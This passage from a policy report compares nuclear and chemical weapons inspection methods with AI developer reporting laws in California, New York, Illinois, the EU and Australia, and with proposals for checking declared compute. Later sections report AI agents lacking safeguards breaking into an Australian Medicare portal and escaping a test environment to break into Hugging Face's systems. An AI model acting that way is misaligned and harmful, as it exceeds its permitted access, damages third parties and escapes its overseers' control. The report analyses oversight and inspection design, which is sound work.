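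Let N be the number of declared items, d the number falsified, and n the number that inspectors choose at random. Each falsified item has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. The chance that all d escape is approximately that figure multiplied by itself d times. Inspectors set this equal to β, the chance they are willing to accept of missing them all, and solve for n:

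(1 − n/N)^d ≈ β

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

With 1,000 cans, 10 of them falsified and a 5% chance of missing all 10, β^(1/d) is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.741. The inspectors therefore need to measure about 1,000 × (1 − 0.741), or 259 cans. An exact calculation, which assumes they never measure the same can twice, gives 258.

A country could also take the same 8 kg of plutonium in small amounts from many cans. The table shows how that changes the inspectors' task.

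| Cans falsified | Share taken from each can | Cans to measure for a 5% chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 259 |
| 20 | 50% | 140 |
| 100 | 10% | 30 |
| 200 | 5% | 15 |

When the same loss is spread over more cans, inspectors can detect it by measuring fewer cans, but each measurement must be more precise. A quick radiation reading can show that a can contains no plutonium, while detecting a 5% loss may take careful weighing and a laboratory sample. Inspectors therefore check many cans quickly and a few very precisely.

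The formula assumes that measuring an emptied can always reveals the fraud. If the instrument detects only 80% of emptied cans, the sample must grow to about 324. The inspectors must also keep their choices secret until the operator can no longer swap cans. If they accept a 50% chance of missing all 10 emptied cans, they need only 67 measurements.

With this method, inspectors choose the sample size based on the amount of plutonium that would matter and the risk they will accept. Unlike a tax risk score, it doesn't require them to know how common cheating is. Inspections normally produce no hits, which is informative because a large falsification would probably have produced at least one.

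However, N includes only declared items. If the country keeps ten more cans in an undeclared building, inspectors could measure all 1,000 declared cans and learn nothing about the other ten. The same limit would apply to proposals to sample declared AI chips.

### Correctness and completeness

Before 1991 the IAEA's routine inspections mainly checked that a country's declaration was correct, not that it was complete. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for the nuclear material there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

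In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to adopt alongside their basic safeguards agreement. It requires them to declare more of the activities that a weapons programme would need, such as uranium mining, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. They must also describe every building on a nuclear site.

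The additional declarations give inspectors more figures to compare. If a country declares that a factory made 1,000 centrifuge rotors but has only 600 installed or in storage, it has to explain what happened to the other 400. Inspectors can also check the declarations against satellite images, scientific papers and other countries' export records.

The protocol also gives inspectors wider access. They can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection, and can visit certain other places with 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to remove completely.

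An Additional Protocol allows the IAEA to draw a stronger conclusion about a country but does not guarantee one. Of the 190 countries where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 137 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

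Countries with little or no nuclear material could once sign a short agreement that suspended most reporting and inspections. The IAEA explains in its 2025 report on safeguards that it can no longer draw a conclusion for countries that have kept the original version of this agreement. These countries probably have nothing to hide, but the agency has too little access to confirm it.

Iran shows how the protocol can expose an incomplete declaration. Inspectors used it to visit places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites and found uranium particles at several of them. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. The governing board later asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared material, which *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) provides.

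Inspectors could no longer check even the correctness of Iran's declarations after military attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) sought a special report on Iran's enriched uranium and updated design information for the damaged facilities. The EU later noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. Past measurements, seals and cameras are of limited use if inspectors can't return.

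### Five thousand chemical plants

Countries declare far more chemical sites than inspectors can visit. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The convention lists chemicals of particular concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with few uses apart from weapons, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Countries must also declare "other chemical production facilities", which make unlisted organic chemicals but might be able to make something more dangerous.

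The table combines plant numbers at the end of 2024, from the OPCW's annual report (2025), with the inspections for 2025, from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of site | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 |
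| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 200 |

At the 2025 rate, inspectors would visit the average site in the last group about once every 34 years.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, before the pandemic cut the number to about 80. In its budget decision, member states approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India pressed the OPCW to make sure that it reached 241 (*Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, 2025). But in March 2026 the director-general warned that even the 2026 plan might not be feasible because of poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

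### A weighted draw

The convention requires the OPCW to choose the other chemical plants at random, but allows it to give some plants a higher chance than others. In 2022 the OPCW was still using the method from its *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011), with some changes.

The OPCW first gives each site a relevance score, using information that countries already declare. The score depends on the number of plants, how much they produce, what kind of products they make and whether any of the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. Sites producing 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year get a higher weight than smaller or larger ones, presumably because the largest plants tend to make one bulk product and are harder to convert. The score falls if inspectors have visited the site in the past ten years.

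The OPCW then sorts each country's uninspected sites into three equal groups by score. It combines the top groups from all countries into pool A, the middle groups into pool B and the bottom groups into pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into a fourth pool for repeat inspections. Under the 2011 plan, 85% of first inspections would come from pool A, 10% from pool B and 5% from pool C, so even low-scoring plants would always have some chance of a visit.

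Within each pool, a country's chance of being drawn depends on two sets of points. If it has n sites in the pool and their scores add up to S, it gets:

Geographical points = 1 + √n/2

Technical points = 1 + √S/2

The OPCW averages the country's share of all geographical points and its share of all technical points to get the country's chance of selection. It then divides the geographical part of that chance equally among the country's sites, and the technical part in proportion to the sites' scores.

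The square roots keep countries with large industries from receiving nearly all the inspections. Suppose a pool contains only two countries, one with 4 sites and the other with 400, and every site has a score of 55. The larger country has 100 times as many sites but would receive only about seven times as many inspections. Each site in the smaller country would be nearly 15 times as likely to be drawn as a site in the larger one.

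Inspectors also may not visit a site more than twice a year. A country's combined inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants may not exceed three plus 5% of the number of such sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 sites can therefore receive up to five inspections a year, and one with 340 or more can receive up to 20. For a country with 1,000 sites, that is at most 2% of its sites each year.

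### How well the draw targets relevant plants

The draw moves inspections towards high-scoring sites, though not very strongly. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), sites with scores of at least 100 made up 22% of those open to inspection and 40% of the inspections planned for 2022. Such a site was about 1.8 times as likely to be chosen as in a simple draw. In 2011 the OPCW had expected these sites to receive 54% of inspections, though the mix of sites has changed since.

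Most of the targeting comes from the pools. Within pool A, sites with scores below 10 made up 14% of the total but 25% of the inspections planned for 2022. The rules can explain why these low-scoring sites were over-represented. A site enters pool A if it ranks in the top third of its own country, even if it would rank low internationally. The country weights then increase the chance of inspection for sites in countries that have few sites.

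The scores also have a limited effect within a country, because half the weight in selecting a site does not depend on them. Suppose a country has equal shares of the geographical and technical points, and has two sites in a pool, one scoring 20 and the other 200. The second site's score is ten times as high, but it is only about 2.4 times as likely to be selected.

No one knows whether the high-scoring sites are more likely to break the convention. Unlike the IRS, which could learn from audited returns, the OPCW has had to rely on its inspectors' opinions of which plants are relevant. Its 2024 inspections recorded no uncertainties, so there were no serious breaches from which to calculate a lift. They found 11 cases with issues that needed further attention, and inspectors recommended adding information to declarations in 108 cases. Three visits were wasted on sites that were not open to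 inspection and had been listed because of errors in the declarations. The inspections probably deter some misuse of plants, but these results can't show how much.

Cross-checks produce many warnings but are hard to use. Exporting and importing countries must both declare their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold declared for 2023, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies. Most of these probably came from differences in timing, customs records and reporting methods. Because discrepancies are so common, a single discrepancy is poor evidence of a secret shipment. The IRS's wage mismatches are more useful partly because they are much rarer.

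### Objections to the weights

Member states have argued about the draw for more than two decades. In a leaked cable, the U.S. Embassy in The Hague (2004) describes a Swiss and American proposal that would shift inspections from countries with small chemical industries to those with larger ones, without overwhelming the countries with the most plants. A workshop helped delegations understand the method, but serious political disagreements remained. Sengupta (2018), in a statistical paper on the problem, also describes the selection method as much debated.

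The basic conflict is over how to distribute inspections fairly. If every plant had the same chance, a few countries would receive most of the inspections. If every country had the same chance, inspectors would visit plants in small countries constantly and most plants in large countries almost never. The square roots are a compromise, and so is a guideline that at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of countries with sites open to inspection should be inspected each year. The 2022 plan covered 53%. In 2025 inspectors visited 39 countries, just under half of the 80 that had such sites at the end of 2024.

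Member states have also never agreed on how to use the convention's third selection factor, their own proposals about which plants to inspect. The OPCW leaves these proposals out of its selection method, which it calls an interim measure. Proposals could bring in intelligence that no declaration contains, but a country could use them to burden a rival's industry.

Some countries complained about repeat visits to the same plants, so the OPCW changed the method in 2019 to make early returns less likely. The problem may return, because by 2022 three-quarters of the countries with sites open to inspection had few or no uninspected sites left. The OPCW expected only four or five countries to still have many in the coming years. The annual limits prevent inspectors from concentrating on those countries, so they will have to make more repeat visits elsewhere or leave some capacity unused.

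### Inspections beyond the declarations

Both treaties also allow inspections of sites that a country has not declared. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if it considers a country's information inadequate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory.

| | Routine inspection | Nuclear special inspection | Chemical challenge inspection |
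|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The IAEA or the OPCW | The IAEA | Another member state |
| Where it can take place | Mainly declared sites | Declared or undeclared sites | Declared or undeclared sites |
| How a country or governing body can stop it | The country can break the treaty by refusing | The country can refuse, but the IAEA's board can order it to comply | Three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can vote to block it within 12 hours |
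| Use so far | Over 3,000 nuclear and 200 chemical industry inspections in 2024 | Romania in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 | None by July 2025 |

Romania's case was easy because a new government invited inspectors to examine the previous regime's secret work. North Korea's was a harder test. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, under 100 grams, in a single operation. Samples that inspectors took at the declared plant indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had more than it declared. American satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold waste from the work. When the IAEA requested a special inspection of both, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Careful checks of the declared material had shown that the declaration was probably false, but the agency could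 not force its way into the undeclared sites.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). A government that suspects a violation may hesitate because it may have to reveal how it obtained its information, and because the accused country can claim to have been cleared if the inspectors find nothing. Inspectors may also reach the site too late. The convention requires at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country and allows up to 108 more hours before they enter the site, so the country could have five days to move a small stock of chemicals.

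Governments have disagreed about whether that is a good enough reason to leave the procedure unused. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never demanded an inspection. The law journal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) criticises the air strikes that an American-led coalition carried out after a chemical attack in Syria in 2018, and argues that requesting a challenge inspection would have been the better response.

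Countries have preferred milder procedures. They have asked the OPCW for help with investigations in places including Britain, Germany, Malaysia and Ukraine. They can also request a formal clarification, which does not give inspectors access to any site. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that five European countries sent such a request to Russia in March 2026, after concluding that a toxin had killed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Mauritania, Chad and Benin had earlier asked Sudan for clarification about allegations of chemical weapons use there, which the OPCW's staff had no authority to investigate on their own initiative.

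Syria offers the best evidence of how much a declaration can leave out. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals and all 27 production facilities it declared. But Syria later amended its declaration 20 times, adding another production facility, four research facilities and work on six more chemical agents. Inspectors had raised 26 problems with the declaration by the end of 2024, and 19 remained unresolved in March 2026.

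Progress became easier after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW now believes that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, and its staff visited 20 of them between March 2025 and March 2026. They also interviewed former weapons experts and received more than 50,000 pages of documents from the new authorities. Inspectors could not have obtained this information by sampling the declared sites, however large the sample.

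Inspectors can arrive too late even when a government cooperates. In August 2025 former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until 27 January 2026, when officials reported that the cylinders were gone. The next day the authorities said that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

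## Reports that AI developers must file under current law

California and the European Union already require the companies that train the most capable AI models to file reports, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. These reports are mostly prose, such as summaries of risk assessments and accounts of incidents. They are harder to verify than a declared amount of plutonium, which a weapons inspector can check by weighing the can. Only the EU's law clearly lets officials examine a model themselves.

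Under all four laws, who must file depends partly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written in FLOP. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws and finds their thresholds almost identical. The state laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

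| Law | In force | Regular filings | Deadline for incident reports | What officials can do next | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally quarterly | 15 days | Sue for penalties | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Quarterly summaries, and a disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours | Write further reporting rules, sue for penalties | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
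| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Quarterly summaries, and a yearly disclosure statement | 72 hours | Read a redacted private audit, sue for penalties | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Notice of each model that passes 10^25 FLOP | "Without undue delay" | Demand documents, evaluate the model, order changes, impose fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

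In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In the law's most regular filing, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These models may be more capable and less restricted than the ones the developers sell.

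The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies "catastrophic" only to a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to do so in one of three ways: by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

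The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The law doesn't specify what fields or units they must use. The IRS can sort millions of tax returns by a single line, but an official with summaries from five companies may have to read all of them and still be unable to tell which company's risk has risen since the last quarter.

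Developers also largely write the standard that officials hold them to. Each large developer must by law publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Suppose one company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before its staff use it, and another promises to test "where appropriate". If both skip the test, only the first has clearly broken its promise. A company that wants to avoid penalties has a reason to promise less, although a vague framework may look bad to customers and the press.

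Officials have few independent records to check a summary against. They can compare it with the transparency report that the developer must publish with each new model, but the same company writes both. Members of the public can report incidents to the office, though they rarely see what happens inside a laboratory. The developer's employees are probably the best source of independent information. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents for reporting a substantial danger or a violation of the law. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

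An official who doubts a summary can do little under SB 53 itself. Developers may redact what they publish and must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law gives no agency a right to read it. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and would have to obtain evidence through general investigative powers or the lawsuit. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

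### New York's rules and Illinois's auditors

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The law copies much of SB 53, but developers file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can write rules requiring additional reports. It could use such rules to make the quarterly summaries comparable, for instance by asking every developer how many of its internal agents can reach the internet and how many attempts to evade controls the developer has detected. Wiley Rein does not mention any power to inspect a developer or test its models.

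Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement in both New York and Illinois. It lists the company's names, addresses and main owners, and in Illinois it also lists three contacts for official inquiries. The statements give regulators a list of who should be filing, though they don't help anyone judge risk. American safety inspectors have no such list for workplaces. Either state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement.

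A company could still train a model above the threshold without telling anyone. SB 53 accounts for this risk by directing California's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered when it gives its yearly advice on the law's definitions.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. This audit is the closest any of the three states comes to an inspection, and it doesn't depend on a filing because every large developer must have one.

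The audit has several weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, can require the auditor to work on its premises, and can restrict note-taking. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, applies the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries, but puts the duty to report incidents in a separate section. An auditor following that text might never look for incidents that the company should have reported. State officials would receive only a redacted copy of the audit, even if they asked for more.

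### From notification to evaluation in the EU

The EU AI Act's compute threshold is a tenth of the American states' threshold. A company that offers general-purpose models in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", though the company can argue that it doesn't. The company must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

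If a company fails to notify the Commission about a model, officials can still designate it. A panel of independent scientists can also alert officials to a model it is concerned about. The company must keep technical documentation that includes the model's training compute and energy use, and provide it on request. Officials could check whether the two figures are consistent, but both come from the company.

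The Commission can demand further documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risk, it can evaluate the model with its own staff or appointed experts, who may ask for access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Similarly, a bank's ratios can lead supervisors to visit it early.

The notification mostly shows that a model exists and is large. The Commission can use it to choose which models to ask about, but will have to rely on the documents that follow to decide whether to evaluate one.

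### The lapsed American plan

For about a year the United States was building a similar system. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

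The department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Each quarter, companies would have declared any covered activity under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions, and they would have had 30 days to answer. It expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports and inspect records and premises. The federal plan therefore had a firmer legal basis than SB 53 does for following up a filing with an inspection. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

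Critics had also objected that compute is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and methods can make a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP more capable than an older one trained with 2 × 10^26, and a developer can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer. Supporters of thresholds replied that compute is easy to estimate before training ends and that a compute threshold excludes nearly all companies that pose no such risk.

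Compute is a reasonable way to decide which companies must file, provided lawmakers update the threshold, but a poor way to rank those companies by risk. The federal government has not settled on a new compute threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 executive order set up a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models but left the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency.

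### Whether a filing has led to an inspection

Outsiders would have trouble telling whether any of these filings has led to an inspection. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force. California has required filings since January 2026 but exempts incident reports and quarterly summaries from its public records law. If one of those reports or summaries prompted the Attorney General to investigate, the public might not find out unless the state sued. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers over these models only since August 2026.

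Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the report will contain only anonymous, combined information. The law doesn't require the office to disclose how many inquiries the state opened or what prompted them. Disclosing this would reveal no trade secrets, and without it California will have trouble showing how much incident reports contribute to inquiries. The EU has the same problem with country-by-country tax reports, whose contribution to audits nobody has counted.

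### Which model, claim or incident to examine

A tax authority must choose among millions of returns, but an AI regulator may oversee only a handful of companies. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as firms that a $500 million revenue threshold would cover. A regulator with enough staff for five inspections a year could inspect all five, just as bank supervisors inspect every bank, so a score ranking them would add little.

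Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Developers make many claims about what each model can do and how they control it. If a company made 60 claims about each of eight such models, an inspection team with time to test 20 claims would have to choose them from 480.

The filings could help an inspector choose what to test. An inspector might start with the claims a developer relies on most, such as a claim that software blocks its agents from reaching outside systems. If an incident report describes an agent that reached one anyway, the inspector knows to test that control. A risk assessment that changed sharply since the last quarter, or that no outside evaluator reviewed, would also deserve attention. The inspector should also test a few claims at random, so that the developer can't predict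 which claims will be tested.

Random selection works much less well for finding incidents, because they are rare and the logs are enormous. One OpenAI review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If one run in ten million included a break-in, an inspector would have to check about 30 million random runs for a 95% chance of finding one. Software has to do most of the searching, so an inspector may learn more by testing the company's software than by reading runs. For example, the inspector could plant records of fake break-ins in the logs and count how many the software finds.

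### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The review described in Information Age uncovered an incident that is a test case for what the reporting laws would cover. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

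OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The total delay was 84 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and about two-thirds of it had passed by 12 August. OpenAI attributed the rest to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

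SB 53 was in force throughout but probably did not require a report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack by a model can count as a catastrophe only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Public accounts describe the agent getting around the portal's defences, but they do not describe it deceiving OpenAI.

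In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that even this breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so their shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped. The EU's definition of a serious incident centres on harm to people, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, so it would probably not have covered a break-in to a statistics website either.

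If the Medicare breach had counted as a reportable incident, a 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. A 72-hour deadline would have required one by 15 August. Neither would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI documented the breach, because the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred.

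The report would also have gone to officials in California, New York or Illinois. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Australia would have depended on the US federal government to forward the warning.

Quarterly summaries would not have filled the gap. They cover assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a developer could summarise one accurately without listing every break-in that caused little damage. If the summaries followed calendar quarters, the one for July to September would also have come after the email. In a more useful filing, a developer would state how much of its agents' activity it had searched for break-ins, how soon after the activity it had done so, and by what method. An accurate filing from OpenAI in mid-July would have shown that it had not yet found out what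 its agents had done in June.

OpenAI's voluntary reports had a similar gap. On 16 September, six days after the email, the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware points out that the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them. OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, which is reasonable because publishing a weakness before the victim has fixed it invites further attacks. But a reader who took the six reports as a complete list would have been misled about the most serious kind of case. A confidential report to a regulator would disclose such cases without making the weakness public.

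The Australian government was slow as well. The email arrived in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and they first saw it about 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. A 72-hour reporting deadline achieves little unless staff read the reports promptly.

The email led to an official task force and a forensic investigation. However, the police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

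### Australia's proposal

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate duties for frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents "rapidly", publish a safety framework, and adapt to new rules as the technology changes. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Officials could therefore test a model after reading a worrying report about it.

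The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One is to consider requiring reports, by set deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. Such a duty would have covered both the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, because it applies even when no one is hurt. It would also produce many more reports than SB 53, including trivial ones, so the regulator would need staff to sort them.

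The review also suggested making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, and limiting how the government may use information that a company reports voluntarily. Without such limits, a company that finds an old break-in in its logs might have to choose between silence and supplying evidence for its own prosecution. Employers who keep honest injury logs face a milder version of this problem. But if the limits were too generous, a careless company could protect itself by reporting everything. A sensible compromise would protect prompt reports of incidents while leaving the company liable if officials discover the same facts independently.

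The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a reportable incident or "rapidly", or decided how large the penalties will be.

### Bills in the US Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

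| Proposal | Main sponsors | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Prescribes the least |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. The original version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It would have required developers to report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The government would have licensed those organisations and could have suspended a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are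 lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on advanced AI has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Government inspectors or private auditors

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach illustrates the main argument for government inspectors. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside inquiry, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A bank examiner would not accept these terms. Inspectors with legal powers could follow the evidence beyond the agreed questions and would not have to worry about whether the company would hire them again.

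Access to the model may matter most when the inspector suspects a false report. Goyal and colleagues trained software to detect when a developer had substituted a model's response to one input for its response to another. Seeing the model's internal calculations was decisive. Asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than internal access in measuring whether a model treated two groups unequally. Both tests used small models built for the study, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. They still suggest that regulators should base an inspector's access on the claim being checked.

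Opponents of government inspectors also have good arguments. Governments may struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, since AI companies compete for the same experts. Australia's professional body for technology workers asked of the government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" Each person with access increases the risk that someone will leak trade secrets or help steal a model. An agency that can halt a company's work could use that power to favour a competitor or punish a critic.

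Private auditors avoid only some of these problems. Latham & Watkins warns that few firms may qualify for Illinois's audits, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. Private auditors also need access to the same secrets, and the companies they examine pay them. The main advantages of private auditors are that competing firms could develop different methods and that officials could not easily direct all of them for political ends.

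Government evaluators based permanently inside a company would learn more about its models than visiting evaluators could, but they might come to depend on its staff and share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators regularly between companies would reduce that risk and let them compare how different developers handle the same problem, which is hard to do from summaries that each company writes in its own way.

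With so few companies to cover, a government could afford a small permanent team for each and still pay outside specialists to test particular claims. Each team would need the right to choose its own questions, query the models involved and read unredacted records. Without those rights, they would face the same limits as the three researchers at OpenAI.

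## Proposals for checking declared AI compute and development

Whether an AI company has to file under the American and European laws depends largely on its models' training compute, which the company calculates itself. Researchers have proposed ways to standardise that figure and check it against records that someone else keeps. Other proposals would have outsiders examine things that compute records don't cover, such as a model's safeguards or whether staff understand the code their AI systems write. Very little of what has been proposed is in use.

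### What goes into the total

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles:

1. Count all the money and compute that the developer spends on a model, including on failed attempts.
2. Leave out what others spent on resources that the developer obtained free, such as open models.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
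4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

To see how much the first three matter, suppose a company trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, known as the teacher.

| Activity | FLOP | Counting only the final run | Under the seven principles |
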